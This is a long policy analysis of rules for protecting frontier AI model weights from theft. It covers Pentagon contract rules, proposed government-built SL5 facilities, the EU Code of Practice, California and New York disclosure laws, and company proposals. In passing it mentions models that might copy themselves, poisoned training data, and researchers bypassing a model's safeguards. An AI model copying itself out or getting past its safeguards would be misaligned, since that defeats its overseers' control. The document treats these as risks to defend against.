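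The False Claims Act allows triple damages. If a court treated the whole of a $200 million contract as the government's loss, the company would owe $600 million, or just over three days of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Employees can also bring these cases and keep a share of the money, so a company that exaggerates its security takes some risk even if no outside assessor checks it.

### Which companies and models it covers

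Section 1513 applies to any company, including cloud providers, that has an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. It protects source code, model weights, training data, research methods and the software used to test a model, so it is broader than RAND's 2024 scale. The framework must also deal with insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data and tampering.

However, the law covers only AI systems that the Pentagon has acquired. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a model from last spring while its own researchers use a much better one. The law would protect any methods that went into the older model, including those the newer one shares, but not the newer model's weights, which a thief would want more.

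It is also unclear how far the rules will reach into a developer's own systems. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A thief who could not get into those networks could try to steal the developer's own copy of the weights. The law's definition is broad enough to cover every copy, but under the law requirements should also be "narrowly tailored" to the work each contractor does. A developer could use that phrase to argue for strict protection only on the government's network. The contract rule would have to exclude that reading explicitly.

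### Tiers of protection

The framework must be risk-based, with protection proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do. A program that sorts maintenance records might need only ordinary controls, while a model that can find unknown software flaws would need far more. The law does not set the number of tiers or use RAND's levels.

It is more specific about the top tier, which covers the most capable systems that attackers are most likely to want. Contractors must give these systems protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the computer systems the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information.

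That would be a large improvement on SL3, but it probably falls short of SL5. The SL5 draft starts from a Pentagon baseline for secret information and adds dozens of controls. Government systems also get hacked, as the suspected Chinese intrusion into CIA and FBI networks suggests.

Another clause could weaken the top tier by requiring the Pentagon, where feasible, to design the extra requirements to apply to all of its software, although it may add parts specific to highly capable AI. General rules work well for encryption and staff vetting, but they are less useful for secure enclaves for model weights or chips that hide a model from its own server, because ordinary software needs neither.

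### Weighing security against speed

The Pentagon must weigh the security benefits of each requirement against the harm of slowing AI development. It must also consider the effect on America's technological leadership and explain the trade-offs openly where it can, but the law provides no formula for weighing them.

Whether strong security is worthwhile depends on whose lead the Pentagon measures. A single company worries about American rivals that may be only three months behind. By the earlier break-even estimate, strong security is worthwhile for that company only if the annual risk of theft without it exceeds 43 percent. If a rule slowed all the leading American companies equally, the lead over foreign rivals would be the one that matters. For a one-year lead, the break-even risk is about 15 percent. An analysis from the country's point of view should therefore favour more security than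 any one company would choose.

The Pentagon may not do the analysis that way. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) contrasts the clause with a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its buying procedures so it could bring in the newest models quickly.

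Lawfare, a publication on national security law, sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity than on other safety questions, because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it "securely". But the Pentagon may well want secure AI on its own networks and still resist rules that slow its suppliers' research. Most of the burden of SL4 and SL5 falls on that research.

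### What became of the June report

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, which must include its own timetable, milestones, funding and measures of progress. Contractors will therefore not know their deadlines until the Pentagon has written it. The section's only fixed date is for a progress update to the congressional defence committees, due on 16 June 2026 according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

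That date has passed, as the Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* pointed out. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published the update, the framework or a contract rule. It may have sent the update to Congress privately, since the law does not require it to tell the public, but contractors could not follow a general contract rule without seeing it. Unless the Pentagon has put new terms into individual contracts, section 1513 probably does not yet bind any company.

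Congress was stricter about the Pentagon's own systems. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for the AI it uses, and required a report by 31 August. The report was to cover current practices, gaps and any further powers or resources the Pentagon needs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

The July suspension of outside checks under CMMC, the Pentagon's certification programme for contractors, has made section 1513 harder to carry out. Under the law, the Pentagon must build the AI framework on existing programmes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. In September the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that checks should be continuous (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Continuous checks would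 suit AI companies, whose systems change every week, and section 1513 already calls for continuous monitoring. But assessors asked how the Pentagon would prove that contractors were following the rules, and Davies acknowledged it still had to work this out.

Crowell & Moring trace CMMC to the defence act for fiscal 2020. If the AI rules took as long as CMMC did, contractors would face their first obligations around the end of 2031. The Pentagon could move faster this time because it has far fewer companies to deal with.

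Another part of the 2026 act requires a wider framework for assessing AI models, including their security. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the definition of a major system excludes research systems and any system with fewer than 500 users a year. A very powerful model that the Pentagon gives to 50 specialists would not count.

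### Proposals to fill the gap

Under a proposed Senate bill, the Pentagon would at least learn how secure its AI suppliers are. Vincent reports that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the bill in October 2026. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The Pentagon would have 180 days to issue the reporting rules. Companies would then have to describe their security measures, say who has access to their weights, and certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights and seven days to report a serious weakness in a model.

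The bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so a company could report weak protection every quarter without having to improve it. But the Pentagon could use the reports when it awards the next contract, and a company that certified something false might be liable under the False Claims Act. The reports could also help settle disputes like the one over the December ratings.

Civilian agencies may get their own rules. In February 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, proposed a contract clause called "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". According to the law blog Password Protected, the clause would impose significant new requirements on companies that supply AI to the government.

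### Companies can turn the contract down

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $200 million in about 26 hours. If a company made 30 cents of profit on each dollar of government revenue, it would need about $2.2 billion in extra contracts to offset the $667 million that stronger security cost shareholders in the earlier example. These figures don't count any lost research time.

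Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on the use of its models for surveillance and warfare, and it was not part of the agreements in May. Its third-quarter revenue shows that a leading company can lose this customer and still prosper, though Anthropic might have earned more with the Pentagon's business. While the dispute lasts, section 1513 may have little influence on one of the companies that foreign spies most want to steal from.

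The contracts seem to matter to companies beyond their dollar value. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 technology companies were proposing safety measures to the White House to keep receiving federal contracts. Freshfields also expects the requirements to extend deep into the supply chain. If defence manufacturers could use only AI from developers that met the standard, a developer that refused would lose those manufacturers as customers too.

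Crowell & Moring think the Pentagon's rules could become a de facto standard for the wider market. That is plausible where companies find it cheaper to run one secure system than two. But a company might build a separate, well-protected service for the government and leave its research network as it was. The purchasing rule would then add secure facilities without making the model weights much harder to steal.

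### A national sprint towards SL5

In 2025, Nevo proposed that the government develop the hardest protections itself or pay others to do so. The White House would coordinate a national effort over two to three years, involving the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and others. Each part is meant to be useful even if the rest never happens.

**Facilities.** The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, what it would take to build one, and whether existing sites could be converted. It would then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train large new ones. If the pilots worked, the Pentagon or the Energy Department would lead construction of full-scale facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Energy Department's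 national laboratories.

Building a pilot first limits the money at risk. If a $30 billion facility has a one-in-three chance of failing because of a flaw that a $1 billion pilot would reveal, the pilot saves an expected $10 billion. It also delays the full facility, unless the government designs that facility while still testing the pilot.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does. It would also make formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified, usable by companies without specialists. On hardware, Nevo wants the government to release some of the anti-tamper technology it has been reluctant to share. Public research on secure chips should continue at least until a prototype works in realistic conditions, because companies often do not adopt laboratory results on their own.

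Government agencies would help companies screen staff who have access to sensitive systems. Nevo accepts that this may require exceptions to employment law, and cites nuclear power as a precedent. Such exceptions could also make the staff monitoring in the SL5 draft workable in California. Employees who receive threats would have a clear way to get government help, and employees who could undermine a system on their own might eventually get protection.

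Intelligence agencies would warn companies about specific threats and speed up security clearances so that more employees could receive classified warnings. In the quarterly attack exercises, government hackers would sometimes start with an employee's login to test whether the defences stop an insider. Companies would have to fix critical faults quickly.

### What the government has begun

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 overlaps with Nevo's ideas on facilities. It called for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others to lead work on new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and for agencies to make more use of classified computing for AI. The NIST workshop in July 2026 discussed secure-room rules adapted to AI data centres, which suggests that work on standards is under way. However, the plan's high-security data centres are for military and intelligence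 use, so they would not make a company that trained its models elsewhere any safer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists several smaller steps. The act directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by nation-states. It also bars the Pentagon from closing certain teams that test its defences unless it first gives Congress a certification.

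| Part of Nevo's proposal | Closest government step | What the proposal would add |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Action Plan calls for standards for high-security data centres | A study of a complete SL5 site |
| Pilot sites | Eight companies agree to run AI on classified networks | Sites that test SL5 protections |
| Full facilities | 2026 act deals with the energy needs of data centres on military bases | Tens of billions of dollars for SL5 construction |
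| Research | DARPA already works on safer code and formal verification | A programme specifically for frontier AI |
| Staff vetting | Senate bill would make large contractors report who has access to weights | Screening help and changes to employment law |
| Threat intelligence | 2026 act orders NSA guidance | Regular warnings and faster clearances |
| Attack exercises | 2026 act protects some Pentagon testing teams | Quarterly attacks on important AI systems |

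Most of these steps produce documents or protect the government's own systems, and more may follow. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a set of proposals from May 2026, contains a plan to modernise the Pentagon's Top Secret networks, including their AI computing equipment. It would also set up a system for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon. Neither proposal would pay for security at an AI company.

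The 2015 law that set up voluntary sharing of cyberthreat information between companies and the government expired on 30 January 2026, and Congress was still considering its renewal in April. Companies have less reason to report threats while their legal position is uncertain.

### Whether public money would subsidise rich companies

AI companies could afford much of this themselves. A $30 billion facility would cost less than a quarter of the $131 billion that Anthropic has on hand. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that companies are responsible for safeguarding their models (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should pay to protect some of the most valuable private property in the world.

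Nevo's answer is that competition and harm to outsiders can make SL5 unprofitable even for a company that can easily afford it. Public money also goes further when several companies can use the result. A $1 billion research programme that helps five companies costs $200 million per company. None of the five has much reason to pay for the whole programme if its rivals can use the results for free.

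Shared buildings are harder to assess because they could make losing at least one model less likely but losing all of them more likely. Suppose three companies each spend $10 billion on their own facility and, under the formula used earlier for a top state attacker, each has a 17 percent chance of theft. The chance that a thief gets at least one of the three models is about 42 percent. If the companies instead shared a $30 billion facility that protected all three models equally, the chance of a break-in would fall to about 7 percent. But a single break-in might expose all three models, whereas the chance of losing all three from separate sites is under half a percent. The shared site would be a much greater obstacle to a spy service that needs only one frontier model, but a saboteur who wanted to stop American AI research might prefer it as a target.

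The government can also recover its money through rent. To recover the cost of a $30 billion facility over ten years, it could charge five companies $600 million a year each, before interest and running costs. That is a little over three days of Anthropic's current revenue. The government would still carry the early risk. The main danger is that the companies might not move in, because working there would slow them down. The government could ask tenants for binding commitments before starting full-scale construction.

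Public funding can also give companies a reason to wait. A company that expects the government to build an SL5 site in 2030 may put off building its own. To limit this, the government could restrict aid to protections beyond SL3 and require companies to pay for everything up to SL3.

The objection is weakest against help that companies cannot buy. Companies cannot make the NSA share what it knows about Chinese hacking teams, and a commercial tester cannot legally do everything a state attacker would. The government's anti-tamper technology is not for sale either. These forms of help would cost far less than a data centre and transfer little cash to shareholders, so they are a sensible place to start.

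### Whether it gives the state too much power

If several companies kept their best models in Pentagon facilities, officials could threaten to lock a company out during a dispute, or demand a copy of its weights. When Anthropic quarreled with the Pentagon, it could refuse terms on surveillance and warfare and carry on with its business. Its bargaining position would have been much weaker if the Pentagon had owned its main research site.

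Governments also use their buying power for purposes unrelated to security. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI that supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A future administration could attach different political conditions. Vetting carries a similar risk because officials who decide who may enter a facility can influence whom a company hires, especially if it employs many foreign citizens.

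Critics can also point to the state's growing role as a shareholder. In June 2026 a Senate panel sought limits on the Pentagon's direct investments in private companies, including an oversight board and required briefings to Congress (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). Similar limits would make sense for secure AI facilities.

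Supporters of public facilities can reply that weak security also gives power to a state, the foreign one that steals the model. No American court, legislature or contract would constrain that state. This reply is persuasive if companies cannot reach SL5 without the government, which Nevo thinks is likely for a highly secure data centre. It is weaker for protections that companies could build themselves with government advice.

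The government could run the facilities in ways that reduce the danger. The Energy Department could own them instead of the Pentagon, so that the landlord would not also be the largest military customer. The lease could require a court order before officials copy a model and long notice before they evict a tenant. Companies could also keep the encryption keys, so that the government could guard the building but not read the weights. This safeguard depends on chips that resist physical tampering, which commercial suppliers do not yet claim to offer. Until they do, a company that moved its weights into a government building would have to rely mainly on the lease and the courts.

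## Legal requirements and their deadlines

A law can bind every developer that sells in a market, including those that a purchasing rule doesn't reach because they don't want the contract. The European Union requires frontier AI companies to protect their models, and California requires them to publish how they do it. New York's version of the California law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a particular RAND security level, and the United States has no general federal requirement.

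### The European duty to protect models

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues and published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

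Each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outsiders without state backing, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. The list does not name states, but a frontier company could hardly claim that it does not expect state hackers, so EU officials have grounds to insist on including them.

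The wording on insiders may cause problems sooner. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its current safeguards. A Security Goal with the same exclusion would be hard to reconcile with the Code unless Anthropic could argue that stopping ordinary insiders is enough.

The Code also lists specific measures:

| Area | Main measures |
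|---|---|
| General security | Multifactor login, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Unreleased weights | A register of every copy, 256-bit encryption, confidential computing where appropriate, restricted entry to data centres |
| Software that uses the weights | Security reviews, limits on output, a check of access permissions at least every six months |
| Insiders | Background checks, training, isolation of models that might copy themselves, checks for tampered training data |
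| Assurance | Simulated attacks, outside reviews, rewards for finding flaws, tests of staff integrity, monitoring for intruders |

Most of these measures belong to RAND's SL3 or below. Confidential computing is an SL4 measure, but companies need it only "as appropriate". The list doesn't include air gaps, secure rooms or protection for research methods. A company needs outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, which the company initially judges for itself. It can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A developer already at SL3 would therefore have little more to do, unless its Security Goal required more.

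### The staging clause

The Code lets companies stage their security measures "in line with the increase in model capabilities". This is the closest that any AI law now in force comes to a phase-in, but it sets no dates or fixed levels. With this provision alone, companies would have as little advance warning for construction as they have under their own capability thresholds.

Another part of the Code partly corrects this. Companies must define tiers of risk, describe the security they would need at each tier, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They must send this information, unredacted, to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Suppose a company expects to reach the next tier in 18 months, and its security plan for that tier includes a facility that takes 30 months to build. If the company has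 not started building, the Office can see that the facility will be a year late.

However, the Code does not clearly require the company to start construction. Its yearly review of each framework extends only 12 months ahead, less than half the assumed construction time. The AI Office could close this gap by asking for a construction schedule with each forecast.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might define the tiers. In its hacking example, the company would need SL3 before developing a model that succeeds half the time on problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR warns that its example measures may not be sufficient, and the Code does not prescribe them. Two companies could therefore define very different tiers and both claim to comply.

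### Who signed and what the AI Office can do

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign, so they have to prove in some other way that their security is adequate.

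The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

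Anthropic's third-quarter revenue implies about $67 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be roughly $2 billion. If the company thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying that, the expected fine would exceed the $667 million that extra security cost shareholders in the earlier example. But the AI Office would first have to show that the company's security was inadequate, and the Code sets no firm benchmark. The closest it comes is requiring the company to report how far its measures align with standards and guidance such as RAND's 2024 study.

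The Office has a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These should help it assess models and learn about misconduct, but they do not replace a team that can test a company's security by attacking its network as a state would.

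The EU has already postponed other deadlines in the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments from July 2026 moved the rules for many high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendments could also have delayed the security duty, but enforcement for general-purpose models, which includes that duty, began on time.

### Disclosure in California and New York

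California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders.

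SB 53 sets no minimum for that protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that a company could comply by saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about the risks. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework, though it would have to justify the change within 30 days.

SB 53 makes a company's published promises enforceable while they are in effect and forbids false statements about them. But this gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Anthropic has written a compliance framework for SB 53 that covers the protection of its model weights and is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two such documents can leave its most ambitious security goals out of the enforceable one.

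SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report every theft of model weights. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a theft counts as one only if it results in death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe as the law defines it. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for espionage, the company would probably not have to tell the state. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, and it could contain no thefts even if several had occurred.

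Supporters see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes a bargain in which companies design their own practices and the government checks their claims. The companies' part is further along than the government's. Americans for Responsible Innovation object that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* also says California will need stronger means of assessment and enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, which could have the same weaknesses.

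New York at first came closer to a minimum standard. The RAISE Act required reasonable cybersecurity protections when the legislature passed it in June 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, Davis Polk reports. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what large developers must now describe. The item on unreleased weights closely follows California's wording, and the requirement that protections be reasonable appears to have been removed.

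New York kept one advantage, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that will administer the law. The department has relevant experience because it already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers.

| Law | Attacker covered | Deadline | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects | Enforceable since August 2026; August 2027 for models on sale before August 2025 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
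| California SB 53 | None specified; companies describe their own protection | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general, without routine inspections | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None specified; companies describe their own protection | 1 January 2027 | New state office and attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. State penalties matter to a company of that size mainly because they are public findings that it broke its commitments.

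### The federal position in late 2026

The federal government has focused more on who can use frontier models than on how well companies secure them. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

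Provos (2026) writes in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that the withdrawal came after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on one of the models, Claude Fable 5. In August the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms' ability to run cyber attacks*.

All these measures concern access to models, not their protection. The tests show what a model can do, and export controls restrict who may use it. A company could pass the tests and obey the export rules while leaving its weights on a poorly guarded server. Three bills that Amodei endorsed in November (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) also don't cover the protection of models. They aim to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Section 1513 is the main federal measure that does concern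 protection, and it works only through defence contracts.

The June episode still matters for security because it shows how fast the government can act with its existing powers. Commerce could in principle allow foreign customers to use a model only if the developer protected the weights to a stated level. Such a condition would give companies a strong reason to comply, but it would not cover models that they use only internally.

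### Proposals for a mandatory standard

Anthropic (2026) published the most detailed company proposal, its Advanced AI Framework, in June. It would require large developers to run a security programme for their weights, training systems and internal development processes that could withstand attacks by outsiders and insiders and was "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Companies would regularly test their defences, including those around research methods, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. They would have 15 days to report a theft of weights, even if no one was hurt, which would close the gap in SB 53.

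The framework does not specify which attackers the programme must stop. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released alongside the framework, Amodei goes a little further and says companies should work with the government "to defend against major threat actors". RAND's model of a government mandate is more demanding than either, aiming for something close to SL4 at the largest developers.

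Enforcement is also weaker for security than for other duties. Anthropic proposes fines that rise with global revenue for companies that skip evaluations, publish no safety framework or fail to report incidents, but not for companies that run an inadequate security programme. A legislator who wanted to use the proposal to raise security would need to add that violation and specify the kind of attacker the programme must withstand.

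In July, Anthropic opposed a ban on models with openly released weights and called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The proposed rule concerns release and would not make any company guard its weights better.

Amodei followed in November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, a limit on AI systems improving themselves without human involvement, and control of the industry's overall pace. Security is not one of them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the essay's call for "strong security to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets", but the call appears in a passage about staying ahead of China.

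The November proposal would nevertheless apply earlier in a model's development than a rule tied to public release. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and the government could block either step. If the assessment had to cover theft, a company would need to justify its security before the valuable weights existed.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | Security duty | How it phases in |
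|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | A security programme and regular tests of defences | Outside evaluation of risks within six months; enforcement can start light |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Developers of all sufficiently capable models | None; safety tests before release | No timetable |
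| Amodei, November 2026 | All frontier AI companies | No separate principle | No timetable; Anthropic has begun some steps voluntarily |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill, October 2026 | Companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more | Reports every 90 days; voluntary guidance | Reporting rules within 180 days |

None of the four has a date by which companies must reach a higher security level. In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released the Great American AI Act, but only as a discussion draft for comment.

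Amodei defends moving in stages. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so detailed rules might have burdened companies and still missed the real dangers. Transparency came first because it would produce the evidence for better rules. This reasoning applies better to testing models than to securing them. RAND had published a list of urgent security controls by 2024, and companies could know that thieves would want a future model without knowing whether it would be better at biology or hacking.

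Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Keeping liability would give companies a reason to do more than the law requires. The case for letting states set their own rules is weaker for buildings. If two states set conflicting rules for the same data centre, the company might have to rebuild part of it, so a shared federal specification would be useful.

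*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Two academics whom Stanton interviewed disagree about how much. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump to veto any regulation and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

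### Thresholds that spare small firms

Revenue thresholds protect start-ups from rules they cannot afford, but they also create gaps. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and an $800 million research budget could train a frontier model without falling under the security duty in Anthropic's June proposal. Under SB 53 it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but not describe how it protects the weights. Such a company would appeal to a spy service looking for the easiest target.

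The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic earlier proposed transparency rules with a revenue threshold of around $100 million, a fifth of the figure it now proposes. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The EU's Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports but does not exempt them from protecting a dangerous model. This is better for security than exempting them, because a stolen model is equally useful to the thief whatever the size of the company it came from. The expense is still a problem for smaller companies. A security programme that cost $100 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's.

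Mishcon de Reya describes a common accusation that Anthropic wants rules that only large laboratories can afford to follow. Anthropic's proposed exemption for smaller firms partly answers this, but a growing company would have to meet every requirement as soon as it outgrew the exemption. A law could make this easier by letting smaller developers rent space in a secure data centre built by someone else. It could also phase in paperwork and outside reviews over two years, while requiring basic protection of the model weights from the start.

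### Openly released weights

Like RAND's scale, the EU's security duty does not cover models whose weights the developer has published. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. Anthropic says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and that many of the companies using it publish their weights. If open models trail closed ones by six months, the Code would require developers to protect each new closed model for only about six months.

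A building that takes 30 months to construct can be justified even if it protects each model's secrets for only six months, because it would protect each new model in turn and so preserve the company's lead. The smaller that lead over open models, the less useful the building would be. If open models ever caught up, there would be little reason to guard finished weights, but research methods and the integrity of training would still need protection.

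Before letting a company relax its security under the exemption, regulators should also compare models on each dangerous ability separately, rather than rely on a general ranking. A closed model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but much better at finding software flaws.

Provos objects that Anthropic's proposals would bind law-abiding American companies while open models spread beyond the government's reach. This is a serious objection to requiring permission for releases, since a customer who cannot get an American model may download a Chinese one. It is weaker against a duty to guard unreleased weights, because that duty takes nothing away from customers, though it does slow research.

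Mishcon de Reya also argues that keeping weights closed hinders weaker attackers but does little against those who can train their own model or steal someone else's. The possibility of theft is an argument for better security, because keeping weights closed does not stop a state that can steal them. The firm thinks the case for restriction becomes much stronger once models consistently exceed human experts at hacking. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra suggests that the best models are at least close to that point.

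A company could also avoid the expense of security by publishing its weights. The EU Code would still require it to show that the risks of publication were acceptable, but US law has no general equivalent. According to PPC Land, 77 organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter in favour of open weights in July 2026. Anthropic agreed that open models widen access and strengthen competition, but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, but a defence would take years to prepare.

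Nobody can withdraw weights after publishing them, so any testing has to happen before release. The developer also has to keep the weights secure until the results are in, because a thief could publish them first. A testing rule for open models therefore needs a security rule too, even if the weights need protection for only a few months.

### Rules that age

Any legal threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as training grows more efficient, and so would RAND's proposed tiers. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. At the historical rate of improvement, it would keep covering equally capable models for about 27 months longer than California's. After that, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again or base it on what models can do, an option Anthropic suggests considering.

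California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Americans for Responsible Innovation think this process could work in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year. They doubt that Congress could keep up, and want any federal law to let an agency change which companies it covers and what they must report. But an agency could also weaken the rules quickly, as the Pentagon did when it suspended its contractor checks in a day. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency tighten requirements on its own but requiring it to give notice and publish a justification before relaxing them.

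Rules can also take effect too early. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the main requirements in one proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods and trained assessors that do not exist yet. Companies would be legally bound by these requirements, but nobody could properly check whether they were complying.

This problem affects security rules less at the lower levels, where the controls are familiar and auditors know how to test them. A law could make SL3 binding soon and require companies to start on buildings and staff vetting for SL4. It would require them to pass a full SL4 test later, once enough qualified testers were available. To keep that last requirement from being postponed indefinitely, the law should set its date from the outset and fund the training of testers.

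### Companies that move abroad

A developer that threatened to leave over a security law could not escape the laws now in force just by moving its headquarters. It would also have to give up its customers in the EU and New York. The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a covered model on the European market, and New York's apply to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's law as covering developers that make their models available there.

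A company could sell an older model in Europe and keep its best one for its own research elsewhere. The EU probably could not regulate the better model. The country where the research takes place is best placed to do so, and for most frontier companies that country is the United States.

A move would also be slow and expensive. The company would need new data centres, access to chips that the US government controls, and staff willing to relocate. It might lose the help of American intelligence agencies just as it became easier to steal from, and customers would have reason to ask why it had moved. A leading American company is therefore unlikely to leave over security rules alone.

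Foreign rivals that were never under American law are a harder problem, because they can avoid the slowdown without moving. A state-backed developer may also care little about access to Western markets. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with limits on China's access to chips and data centres, so that American companies have some time to spare. This works only while the chip controls remain effective. Security helps in the meantime, because stealing American weights is one of the cheapest ways around a chip shortage.

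## Whether security can arrive before the models that need it

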